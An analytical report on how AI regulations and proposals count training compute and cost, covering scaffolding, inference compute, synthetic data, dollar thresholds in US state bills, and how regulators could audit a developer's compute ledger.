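Writing software takes almost no computation, but developers can automate part of the work. A program tests many prompts or designs for an agent, which is a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools. It scores them on a set of test tasks, keeps the best, varies them and tries again. Suppose the developer of the invented model, with its 100 billion parameters, tests 1,000 designs on 500 tasks, at 100,000 tokens per task. The search takes 10^22 FLOP, about 0.1% of pretraining. The developer would have to test about 91,000 designs to raise the model's total from 9.09 × 10^24 FLOP to above the European threshold.

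Casper and colleagues would count the search, because they list creating scaffolding as part of development and count everything upstream of the final AI system. They define that system as one or more models combined with other software to accomplish a specific task. Erben and colleagues would leave the search out, because finding a better prompt doesn't update any parameters. The American state laws count training and "material modifications" of a model, and a new control loop is hard to describe as either.

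The annex to the European Commission's guidelines doesn't mention scaffolding. Its general rule covers compute that contributed to "the model's capabilities", so whether compute spent finding a good prompt counts depends on whether the prompt improves the model or only the product. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission describes tools as things other companies need to integrate a model into an AI system, which suggests that scaffolding belongs to the system. If a prompt did count as improving the model, the exclusion for lessons learnt by humans would cover the compute an engineer uses to try prompts by hand, but not the compute used by a program that writes the winning prompt straight into the product.

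As with evaluations, the search becomes part of training if the developer later trains the model on the successful attempts.

### Several models in one system

Suppose a company has five models that each took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It offers them as one product, with a router that sends each request to the model most likely to answer it well. Under the Frontier Model Forum's end-to-end rule, these are still five models, each below the European threshold, because the company never trained them together. Casper and colleagues would count the training compute of all five towards the system, for a total of 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

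The Commission would also reach that total if the company combined the five models into one mixture-of-experts network. Its rule on combined models doesn't seem to cover a router, which keeps the models' parameters separate, so a company near the threshold has a reason to keep its models apart. Keeping them apart might not work in South Korea, where the decree applies its threshold to a "system".

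Erben and colleagues also leave out routers and ensembles, in which several models answer and the system picks the best answer. They accept that such a system can do better than any of its models, but argue that it typically doesn't gain abilities that none of them had. They think a system is unlikely to have dangerous capabilities if none of its models has them.

That is convincing for a router, which can do no better on any one request than the best model available, but less so when one model checks another's work. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts. In 100 independent attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of producing at least one correct answer, so if a second model can recognise that answer, the two together will almost always solve the problem. Erben and colleagues could reply that the first model already had the ability, and that 100 attempts at a problem it can never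 solve would all fail. But a regulator worried about misuse has good reason to care whether a dangerous request succeeds once in 20 attempts or almost every time.

Their rule also conflicts with their practice of adding together the compute for an image model and a language model that a company combines after training, even if the two are never trained jointly. They might say that the combination can do something new, such as answer questions about a picture. Then the test is whether the system has new abilities, not whether any parameters changed, and some systems of cooperating agents might meet it too.

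### How much scaffolding changes

Epoch AI compared OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with and without tools and found that it did significantly better with them. The comparison doesn't depend on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, which it calls speculative, because giving o3 tools took no further training. Epoch AI's other example is Claude Code, in which Anthropic gives Claude access to external tools and databases, making it a far more capable coding assistant.

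A test from September 2026 shows a much larger effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how the model did on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses, the scaffolds that connect a model to a test. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter used OpenAI's own memory features, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work.

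Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. Those two runs used different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is large at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Score in Standard harness | Score in Provider Adapter | Cost in Standard harness | Cost in Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
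| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens on games that both harnesses solved at the same setting. Adding the compute used in these runs to Astra's training compute would therefore give the weaker configuration the higher total.

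OpenAI had found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

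OpenAI explains that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards it removes something they learnt to rely on. The training total already includes the compute for learning to use that reasoning. The results are therefore good evidence that a model with a fixed training total can perform very differently in different software, but weaker evidence that scaffolding creates abilities the model lacked. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed rules and a narrow scope, so the gap between harnesses may be smaller on other work.

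In another ARC Prize test, Astra built part of the scaffolding itself. ARC Prize gave it a protected environment for running code, and Astra wrote tools for each game, such as search algorithms, planners and programs for reading the board. In a maze game with guards, it began with a route-finding program, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. Even the Casper principles would not cover this work, because it happened while the model was in use.

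### Replacing training with use

A developer can also improve results by using more computation per request. The model can reason for longer before it answers, make many attempts, or search through possible next steps. Erben and colleagues recognise that a smaller model might reach advanced capabilities this way.

Toby Ord estimated in 2025 that using 100 times more compute per answer has roughly the same effect as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If the same relation holds for smaller changes, ten times more compute per answer has roughly the same effect as 100 times more reinforcement learning.

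Suppose the invented model's developer has used 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning, which brings the model's total to 9.19 × 10^24. Increasing this stage 100-fold would raise the total to 1.91 × 10^25, nearly twice the European threshold. The developer could instead get a similar improvement, with no change in the total, by letting the model write 100,000 tokens per answer rather than 10,000. Each longer answer takes an extra 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP, so about 550 million of them would use as much compute as the extra training.

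A company with many customers therefore has a commercial reason to train more. Someone who needs only 100 answers, perhaps for a dangerous purpose, can get the improvement with about one five-millionth of the compute.

Extra compute at the time of use can substitute for training compute only up to a point. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that it could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it, but also describes plateaus where adding more stops helping. A GPT-4-level model, for example, might not be able to use most of a 100,000-fold increase effectively. ARC Prize also notes on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that gains typically level off as models think for longer.

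Training partly determines how much a model can improve with more compute at the time of use before it reaches a plateau. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o, which Epoch AI thinks o1 was based on, scored 48%. Epoch AI attributes the improvement to training in reasoning together with longer thinking, and estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. A small addition to training compute can therefore let a model benefit from a large amount of compute at the time of use, which is not counted as training compute.

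### Whether use should count

A threshold meant to identify capable models should arguably count any compute that makes them more capable. Epoch AI criticizes current thresholds for being based on how a developer made a model rather than on what the model can do with its tools. It expects the gap between a model alone and a well-designed system to widen.

But adding up all use would mostly measure popularity. If a million people each ask the invented model for ten answers a day, at 10,000 tokens per answer, serving them takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP a day. The total would pass the European threshold after about 46 days, even though the model would be no more capable than at release. Developers would also lose one of the main practical advantages of a compute threshold, which is that they can estimate the total before training.

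A limit on compute per answer would not depend on how popular a model is, but customers can get round it by linking many requests together in their own software. Anyone who downloads an open model can also run it for as long as they like. Compute per answer is a poor guide to capability when a better harness can raise a model's score while using fewer tokens.

Erben and colleagues leave out computation at the time of use because it happens after the developer's part is finished. They count techniques that rely on such computation when a developer uses them during training, and they accept that a single threshold covering both training and use could help in some contexts. Their reason fits a downloaded model well, but it is weaker when the developer runs the model on its own chips and decides which levels of reasoning to offer, even if the customer chooses among them.

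*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* also describes serious problems with adding use to the total, and suggests a second threshold instead. A law could cover all models with more than 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, plus models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, whose later training lets them benefit from heavy computation at the time of use. This would cover the invented model once its developer had trained it to reason. The rule's advantage is that it depends only on facts the developer controls and knows before release. However, someone would have to define which training qualifies, since even fine-tuning on worked solutions can make longer answers more useful. The lower figure would also become the threshold for most new models as more developers train their models to reason.

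It seems better to leave computation at the time of use out of the training total and account for scaffolding when testing the model. A regulator could require developers to evaluate each model with the tools and the highest reasoning setting they sell, and to describe the harness. Scores from different harnesses are easy to misread. TNW admits that it compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. In the EU, the Commission could use such tests to designate a model that falls below the threshold, though it would first need a reason to look at that model.

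Excluding compute at the time of use from the total requires a way to distinguish it from training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that monitoring can currently do this from patterns of computation, but warns that those patterns may become more alike. It also finds that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing compute at the time of use.

The Commission's rule on synthetic data may count some computation used to serve customers as training compute. Suppose the invented model's developer stores two months of answers to customers, selects the best and trains the model on them. The answers are synthetic data that the public can't access, so the rule appears to cover the forward passes that produced them, including those for the answers the developer rejected. At 2 × 10^22 FLOP a day, that adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.03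 × 10^25.

The usual reason for counting rejected samples is that the developer needed them to find the good ones. That doesn't apply here, because customers had asked for every answer and the developer would have used the same compute to produce them even if it had never trained on any. The Commission could exclude the compute used to answer customers while still counting the compute used to train on those answers. It would then need to stop developers from presenting their own data generation as customer use.

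## Counting money instead of operations

Some American lawmakers have measured training in dollars, either alone or alongside operations. A developer then has to decide what the work cost as well as which work to count. The laws that California, New York and Illinois eventually adopted use the developer's revenue instead of training cost.

### The dollar tests

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that much computing cost more than $100 million, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the bill. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used the same two tests. Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) used only cost.

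| | Cost test | Compute test | Price to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Over $100 million; over $10 million for fine-tuning a covered model | Over 10^26 operations; at least 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | Average market price of cloud computing at the start of training |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Over $100 million; over $5 million for a model distilled from a frontier model | Over 10^26 operations; none for distilled models | Average published US cloud price at the start of training |
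| Michigan, HB 4668 | At least $5 million for one model, and at least $100 million for all models over 12 months | None | US cloud price when the developer used the computing power |

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* proposed a $20 million threshold for any one model trained in the past five years.

Only the New York text specified which work to price. It limited "compute cost" to the final training run, so a developer could leave out the cost of failed runs, generating data and training a teacher model. The California and Michigan bills based the cost on a "quantity of computing power" without saying what it included, so every dispute about which operations to count would also have applied to the dollar figure.

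The usual argument for a cost test is that it spares small companies. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, from a website campaigning for the bill, stressed that it applied only to models costing over $100 million. Since a new model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million to be covered, the cost test could only reduce the number of models covered. Whether it would have depends on the price of computing. At Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. But according to Willison's *deepseek v3*, Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 81 million chip-hours, which cost $162 million at $2 an hour. The cost test would then have excluded models above 10^26 operations only if the price fell below about $1.23 an hour.

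### Rented chips and owned chips

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed public method for pricing a training run. Its data end in 2023, so its dollar figures are historical, but the method still applies. It calculates the cost of a final run in two ways. The first multiplies chip-hours by a cloud rental price. The second, for developers who own their chips, adds the value the hardware loses during the run to the cost of electricity.

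The second calculation goes as follows for Meta's OPT-175B, assuming that training began a year after the chips became available:

1. An A100 chip cost $15,000 in 2020. Cottier and colleagues multiply this by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network, which gives about $30,600 per chip.
2. Better chips come out and the old ones lose value. After a year the hardware is worth 72% of its original price, or about $22,200.
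3. A year's use costs about 32% of that value, by a straight-line approximation to the same decline. This is about 82 cents an hour.
4. OPT's 992 chips ran for 793.5 hours, or 787,000 chip-hours, which comes to about $640,000. Electricity averages 9% of the total in their data, and adding it brings the cost to about $700,000.

That matches their published estimate for OPT. Their cloud price gives $1.5 million for the same run, and the $2,500 hourly rate in Meta's logbook gives $1.98 million. The highest figure is nearly three times the lowest, although the chips and hours are the same.

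The bills all used cloud prices, even for developers who own their hardware. Two companies with equal chip-hours therefore get equal costs, and a regulator doesn't need to see their purchase contracts. But cloud prices overstate what owners pay, by a factor of about two on average according to Cottier and colleagues.

Even cloud prices vary by customer and contract. Cottier and colleagues asked providers for quotes and found that large customers could negotiate prices well below the public ones, so they used the lower price for a three-year commitment. New York's reference to published prices would have made such discounts hard to claim, while California's "average market prices" left more room to claim them.

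A run's cost also depends on which date's price is used. Suppose a run takes 45 million chip-hours, spread evenly, and the price rises from $2 to $2.50 per chip-hour halfway through. The run costs $90 million at the starting price and $112.5 million at the final price. Under Michigan's rule, which priced each hour when the developer used it, the cost is $101.25 million. Using the starting price lets a developer work out in advance whether the law will apply.

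The amount of computing that a cost threshold represents also changes over time. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips deliver about 38% more operations per dollar each year. At that pace, $100 million buys five times as many operations after five years, and SB 1047 would also have raised its dollar threshold with inflation. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the bill's compute threshold but not its cost threshold, according to Inside Global Tech. If cheaper models had turned out to be dangerous, lowering the compute threshold would not have brought new models that cost under $100 million under the bill.

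### Staff, data and failed runs

A company's spending on a model goes well beyond the final run. Cottier and colleagues' estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, show how much the choice matters:

| What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Lost hardware value and electricity, final run only | $40 million |
| Lost hardware value over the whole development, including experiments and failed attempts | $90 million |
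| The same, with electricity and research staff | Roughly $140 million to $190 million |
| Buying the hardware outright | $800 million |

The third figure is calculated from their finding that hardware made up 47–64% of total development cost in the four models they studied. GPT-4 could fall on either side of a $100 million threshold, depending on which figure in this table is used. Cottier and colleagues consider their figures for lost hardware value and electricity accurate only to within a factor of three or four, even for chips with known prices.

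Electricity makes up only 2–6% of development cost, while staff make up 29–49% if their shares in the company are counted and 19–33% if not. Counting shares would make a poor legal test, because a model would become more expensive whenever investors valued its developer more highly. It is also hard to say how much of each researcher's time went into one model. Cottier and colleagues had to guess this from the lists of contributors in published papers.

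They leave out the cost of acquiring data, which can be large when a company pays experts to write examples or pays publishers for access to text. The bills also left it out, because they counted only the cost of computing.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known figure for the cost of a model, $5.576 million for DeepSeek's V3, can mislead readers who don't know which items it includes. DeepSeek reported that V3's full training took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the $5.576 million cost, which is those hours multiplied by a rent of $2 per hour.

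The rent is an assumption, since DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from the model's size and data that the same run took about 2.5 million hours, only 10% fewer than DeepSeek reported, but puts the cost at $2.9 million because it assumes a price of about $1.16 an hour. At that price, DeepSeek's reported hours would cost $3.2 million. Whether V3 meets Michigan's $5 million test for a single model therefore depends on which plausible rent is used. Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many chip-hours as V3, a comparison that doesn't depend on the rent.

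DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", as quoted in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see how much it matters.) The figure also omits salaries and the extra training of the R1 model that V3 learned from.

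Patel and colleagues call the $6 million figure wrong as a measure of what the model cost. They describe it as the cost of pretraining alone, although DeepSeek's hours also cover the later training of V3. Their own estimates measure other things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $5.6 million | Chip time for training V3, at an assumed rent |
| Over $500 million | Spending on chips over the company's history |
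| About $1.6 billion | Total investment in servers |
| $944 million | Operating those servers |

These figures can all be right. DeepSeek still had the servers after it finished V3, and it shares them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from, for research, answering users and financial trading. Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Training V3 took 1.6% of the 175 million chip-hours those chips provide in a year. Adding the $5.6 million to the $1.6 billion would count some hardware costs twice, because the $5.6 million is based on a rental price, which already covers the use of the machines.

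For a legal test limited to the final training run, $5.6 million is about the right kind of figure. The larger figures are better for estimating what a competitor would need to build a similar company. Low figures for other models need the same care. *Buy versus Build an LLM* gives $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model, but this covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips, which followed further pretraining on 7.5 trillion tokens.

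### Revenue instead of cost

New York dropped its cost tests before the RAISE Act took effect. The National Law Review reports that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the change to match California's law. In the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026), the only remaining monetary test is the $500 million revenue test, which applies only to the heavier duties.

Revenue is much easier to check than training cost, because companies already record it for their accounts and nobody has to choose a price per chip-hour. But revenue doesn't include investment, so a start-up could raise $2 billion, spend $150 million on a final run of 2 × 10^26 operations, and have only the basic duties until its sales grew. Under the first version of the Act, it would have been a large developer as soon as it had trained the model. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the start-up, since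 the Act defines affiliates by control.

### Separate triggers for money and compute

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act generally covered a newly trained model only if it passed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, so a developer could avoid coverage by staying below either one. Casper and colleagues instead recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with duties for anyone who passes one of them, mainly because a developer can substitute one for the other. For example, a developer can pay people to write data, which takes no compute, or use compute to generate it cheaply with a model.

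Suppose the developer of the invented model needs worked solutions to difficult problems. It could pay experts $50 million to write them, or have another model generate them with 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's price. With pretraining and fine-tuning included, the totals are:

| Source of the solutions | Compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 9.09 × 10^24 | About $56 million |
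| Another model | 1.009 × 10^25 | About $7 million |

A law with thresholds of 10^25 FLOP and $50 million would cover both versions of the model if meeting either threshold were enough, but neither version if a model had to meet both.

This works only if the cost includes data. The bills' cost tests would have put the experts' version at about $6 million, because those tests counted only the dollar cost of operations. Casper and colleagues' definitions count a developer's purchases but exclude human labour from development, so they would cover solutions bought from a contractor but might not cover solutions written by the company's employees. A regulator could avoid this inconsistency by counting pay for people who produce training data and leaving out other salaries.

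Casper and colleagues also see each threshold as a safeguard against errors in the other. Their example is a developer that buys answers from another company's model and knows what it paid but not how much compute was used. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 10,000 tokens each from a model with 500 billion parameters would cost $100,000. Generating them would take 10^22 FLOP, worth about $7,000. Converting the whole invoice into operations would overstate the compute 14-fold, so counting the money directly is more reliable. The safeguard is much weaker when a developer calculates cost from its own chip-hours, because an error in the hours then affects both the cost and the compute totals.

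The drawback is that a cost threshold can cover companies with expensive data and small models. A medical firm might pay doctors $60 million to label scans and then train a model with 10^21 FLOP. The firm would pass the $50 million threshold with about 1/9,000 of the invented model's compute, and would have to prepare for catastrophic risks that its model almost certainly doesn't pose. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that strict accounting can be an undesirable burden, but they don't discuss this kind of company.

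Requiring a minimum amount of compute as well would deal with most such cases. For example, the cost threshold could apply only to general-purpose models trained with at least a tenth of the compute threshold, which would be 10^24 FLOP in Europe. The medical firm would be far below that minimum, while the invented model would be covered however its developer obtained the solutions. Developers between the minimum and the compute threshold would still have to keep accounts of both compute and cost, so the cost threshold should be high enough that most of them can immediately tell they are below it.

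## Writing the account and checking it

A developer has to write down what it counted, and a regulator has to be able to check it, whether the law sets its threshold in operations or in dollars. The table shows what each set of guidance counts. "Unclear" means the guidance doesn't address the item or its wording supports more than one answer.

| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
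|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining that leads to the released model | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Activation recomputation | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded in practice | Counted |
| Training steps that engineers undo | Excluded if they form a branch | Unclear | Excluded if they form a branch | Probably counted |
| Abandoned full-scale runs | Excluded | Excluded if they only taught people something | Excluded | Unclear |
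| Small experiments | Probably excluded | Excluded if they only taught people something | Excluded | Unclear |
| Updates in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating answers for reinforcement learning | Unclear | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Running a reward model | Unclear | Probably counted | Counted if the scores suit only this model | Counted |
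| Training a reward model | Probably excluded | Excluded | Excluded unless it trains alongside the main model | Counted |
| Selecting data with a separate model | Unclear | Probably counted | Excluded | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Unclear | Counted | Excluded | Counted |
| Training a teacher model | Probably excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Counted |
| Earlier training of a model the developer builds on | Probably counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
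| Training only for safety | Probably counted | Counted | Counted | Excluded |
| Evaluation | Unclear | Excluded | Excluded | Counted unless it only looks for dangers |
| Searching for better scaffolding | Unclear | Unclear | Excluded | Counted |

The last column assumes that the developer used no resources that were already free to everyone, because Casper and colleagues exempt them. The four sets of guidance agree on most training that updates the released parameters, but on little else.

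### One model, four totals

A new example shows how much these differences matter. The model again has 100 billion parameters, but it trains on 12 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, so pretraining takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developer also did the following work:

- It used full recomputation in the main run, which added 2.4 × 10^24.
- Engineers undid a stretch of half a trillion tokens after the training became unstable (0.3 × 10^24).
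- An earlier run at full size got through 4 trillion tokens before the company gave it up (2.4 × 10^24).
- Small experiments took 4.0 × 10^24.
- In reinforcement learning, the model wrote 2 trillion tokens of answers (0.4 × 10^24) and trained on half of them (0.6 × 10^24).
- A private teacher model with 500 billion parameters wrote 1.6 trillion tokens of the training text (1.6 × 10^24). The company had trained this teacher itself, on 12 trillion tokens (36 × 10^24).

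The next table shows what goes into each total, in units of 10^24 FLOP:

| Activity | Performed | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Recomputation | 2.4 | – | – | – | 2.4 |
| Undone stretch | 0.3 | – | – | – | 0.3 |
| Abandoned run | 2.4 | – | – | – | – |
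| Experiments | 4.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Generating answers | 0.4 | – | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Updates in reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Generating synthetic text | 1.6 | – | – | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Training the teacher | 36 | – | – | – | 36 |
| **Total** | **54.9** | **7.8** | **8.2** | **9.8** | **48.5** |

Each of these totals depends on interpretation. The Forum has no rule on generated answers or synthetic data, and the figure of 7.8 assumes that neither counts without one. It also assumes that the undone stretch is a discarded branch, and that the teacher is a separate model on the grounds that the company never trained the two models end to end. Counting the answers gives 8.2. Counting the synthetic text as well gives 9.8, the same as the Commission's total.

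Erben and colleagues count the generated answers but not the teacher's reusable text. The total of 8.2 includes the answers the developer rejected. Their annex could be read as excluding those answers, which would lower the total to 8.0. Their 20% rule would also allow the developer to leave all the reinforcement learning untracked, since it makes up only 12% of the total, and report 7.2 unless the regulator asked for more.

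The Commission's 9.8 takes four steps:

1. The synthetic text is private, so the compute used to generate it counts. If the company published the text, the total would fall to 8.2.
2. Learning from text that a teacher wrote is a form of distillation, so the exclusion for training parent models applies. If a regulator disagreed and counted the teacher's training, the total would be 45.8.
3. The abandoned run and the experiments only taught the staff something. If the main run had started from the abandoned run's parameters, the total would be 12.2. If software had passed the best experimental settings straight to the main run, the exclusion for human lessons wouldn't literally cover the experiments, and the total could be 13.8.
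4. The undone stretch doesn't count, because the model would be no less capable without it. But those steps did update the parameters for a while, and if they count, the total is 10.1.

The last step decides whether the presumption of systemic risk applies. The company is 2% below the European threshold on one reading and 1% above it on the other, because of work that didn't affect the model. The presumption applies only to totals greater than 10^25, but the Commission wants the figure on the notification form to two significant figures, so a company at 1.01 × 10^25 would report 1.0 × 10^25.

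With the Commission's 30% margin, an estimate of 9.8 × 10^24 means the true figure could be between 6.9 × 10^24 and 1.27 × 10^25. Nearly half of that range is above the threshold. The margin doesn't allow the company to subtract 30% from its best estimate, and it doesn't clearly require the company to notify because of the upper end. The closest guidance is about forecasts, and says a provider may have to notify before training ends if it can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. A company whose best estimate is only 2% below the threshold would struggle to argue that meeting it is unlikely.

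Notifying seems safer for such a company. If it contests the classification, the Commission says it will consider how far the total exceeds the threshold, which helps a company whose model is 1% over. If the company doesn't notify and its model was above the threshold, the Commission can designate the model and fine the company. The duties then apply from when the model qualified, not from the date of the decision.

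The teacher's training makes up about three quarters of the 48.5 total under the Casper principles. The total includes the recomputation and the undone stretch because the chips did that work during the main run. The narrower reading of the later version excludes the abandoned run and the experiments. The earlier version, or a broader reading of the later one, would add them, for a total of 54.9, which is still only about half the American threshold of 10^26.

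### A ledger that someone else can follow

A single total hides all these choices, so Casper and colleagues want developers to produce an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a justification for each estimate and exemption. They compare it to the financial records companies send to regulators, and expect that having to write it would also make companies more careful. They leave the template to regulators and standards bodies.

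Much of the data needed for the account already exists. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many large companies log their compute use by project, and the big cloud companies give customers tools for tracking theirs. But there is no common standard, sometimes even between divisions of one company.

A ledger for the example model under the Commission's guidelines could look like this, again in units of 10^24 FLOP:

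| Activity | Purpose | Method | Estimate | Exemption claimed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Build general capabilities | 6 × parameters × tokens | 7.2 | None | Model configuration; token count saved with the final checkpoint |
| Recomputation | Save memory | 2 × parameters × tokens | 2.4 | Recomputation | Settings in the training code; time per step |
| Undone stretch | Part of the main run until it became unstable | 6 × parameters × tokens | 0.3 | No contribution to capabilities (disputed) | Checkpoint log; engineers' notes |
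| Abandoned run | First attempt at the model | 6 × parameters × tokens | 2.4 | Lessons learnt by humans | Record that the main run started from random values |
| Experiments | Choose the design and data | Chip-hours and utilisation | 4.0 | Lessons learnt by humans | List of runs with sizes, dates and results |
| Generating answers | Material for reinforcement learning | 2 × parameters × tokens | 0.4 | None | Logs that include rejected answers |
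| Updates in reinforcement learning | Improve reasoning | 6 × parameters × tokens | 0.6 | None | Training log |
| Synthetic text | Material for pretraining | 2 × teacher's parameters × tokens | 1.6 | None | The teacher's input and output logs |
| Teacher's training | Make the teacher | 6 × teacher's parameters × tokens | 36 | Parent model in distillation | The teacher's own ledger |

Evidence for an exemption has to support the specific claim the exemption rests on. A chip bill can support the size of the abandoned run, but showing that the company discarded it takes a record of where the main run's parameters came from. A run's stated purpose is more believable if the company wrote it down before the run started than after adding up the total. If a disputed item decides whether the model is above a threshold, as the undone stretch does here, the ledger should give the total with and without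 it.

The ledger should also account for every hour the chips worked, including hours the company thinks it can exclude. Otherwise an auditor can't tell an activity that took no compute from one the company forgot. Suppose the developer used H100 chips, with a model utilisation of 40% in training and 10% when generating text. Leaving aside the teacher's training, the chip-hours would be:

| Activity | Chip-hours |
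|---|---|
| Pretraining, including time spent on recomputation | 5.1 million |
| Undone stretch | 0.2 million |
| Abandoned run | 1.7 million |
| Experiments | 2.8 million |
| Generating answers | 1.1 million |
| Updates in reinforcement learning | 0.4 million |
| Synthetic text | 4.5 million |
| **Total** | **15.8 million** |

If the company's records show 15.8 million hours and the ledger accounts for only 11.3 million, the ledger is missing something, in this case the generation of synthetic text. The utilisation of each activity also matters, because generating the text took nearly as many hours as pretraining but less than a quarter of the operations. An auditor who assumed 40% utilisation for all 15.8 million hours would get 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP, over a third more than the 1.65 × 10^25 that the chips performed, not counting recomputation.

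Erben and colleagues suggest accepting the average number of chips, their utilisation and the total running time instead of a log for every chip, which they think would be unwieldy for the largest clusters. Chip records can't separate programs that share a chip, so a company that mixes counted and excluded work may have to run the two on separate chips, which can slow communication between them.

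### What European law asks providers to write down

The EU asks for less than a full ledger. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation and give the relevant parts to the AI Office on request. Erben and colleagues quote the items that bear on compute:

- the computational resources used for training, such as the number of operations
- the training time
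- the design of the model and of its training process
- the model's known or estimated energy consumption

The European Commission adds that providers must keep this documentation up to date throughout the model's life. It expects them to record how they estimate compute, their assumptions and the uncertainty. A notification should give the estimate and describe the method, including any approximations.

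None of these items lists what the provider left out. The company in the example might have to mention its teacher when it describes the training process, but nothing clearly requires the company to state that the teacher took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP or that the company excluded an abandoned run.

A bigger weakness is that only providers above the threshold have to notify. A company that estimates its model's training compute at 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't notify, and gives the AI Office its documentation only on request. If it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, it may not have to write that documentation, because the Act exempts such models under certain conditions unless they have systemic risk. The company's compute count can therefore determine whether it has to document that count.

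Article 91 of the Act still lets the Office request both the documentation and any further information needed to show compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. But the Office has to know which company to ask. The Commission could make those companies easier to identify by requiring a short ledger from every provider whose total exceeds half the threshold, including those with open models.

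### Checks on a declared total

Erben and colleagues distinguish between providers that understate a model's compute and providers that never declare the model. They discuss several checks, which catch different things. The table applies five of them to possible omissions by the example's developer:

| Omission | Two estimates | Cloud records | Unexpected capability | Map of clusters | Whistleblower |
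|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining understated tenfold | Yes, unless both are false | Yes, if the chips were rented | Possibly | No | Possibly |
| Synthetic text left out | No | Possibly, as unexplained hours | No | No | Possibly |
| Abandoned run excluded although the released model reused its parameters | No | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Teacher sold to customers but never declared | No | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly, as grounds for suspicion | Possibly |

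The easiest check is to compare an architecture-based estimate with a hardware-based one. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance, since estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two. This would catch a serious error, such as ignoring many repeated passes over the same dataset, but it would miss almost everything in dispute here. Leaving out the synthetic text changes the total by a factor of only 1.2, and if the company leaves it out of both estimates, they will still match. It would be sensible to start asking questions when the gap exceeds a factor of two, even if a gap that size proves nothing.

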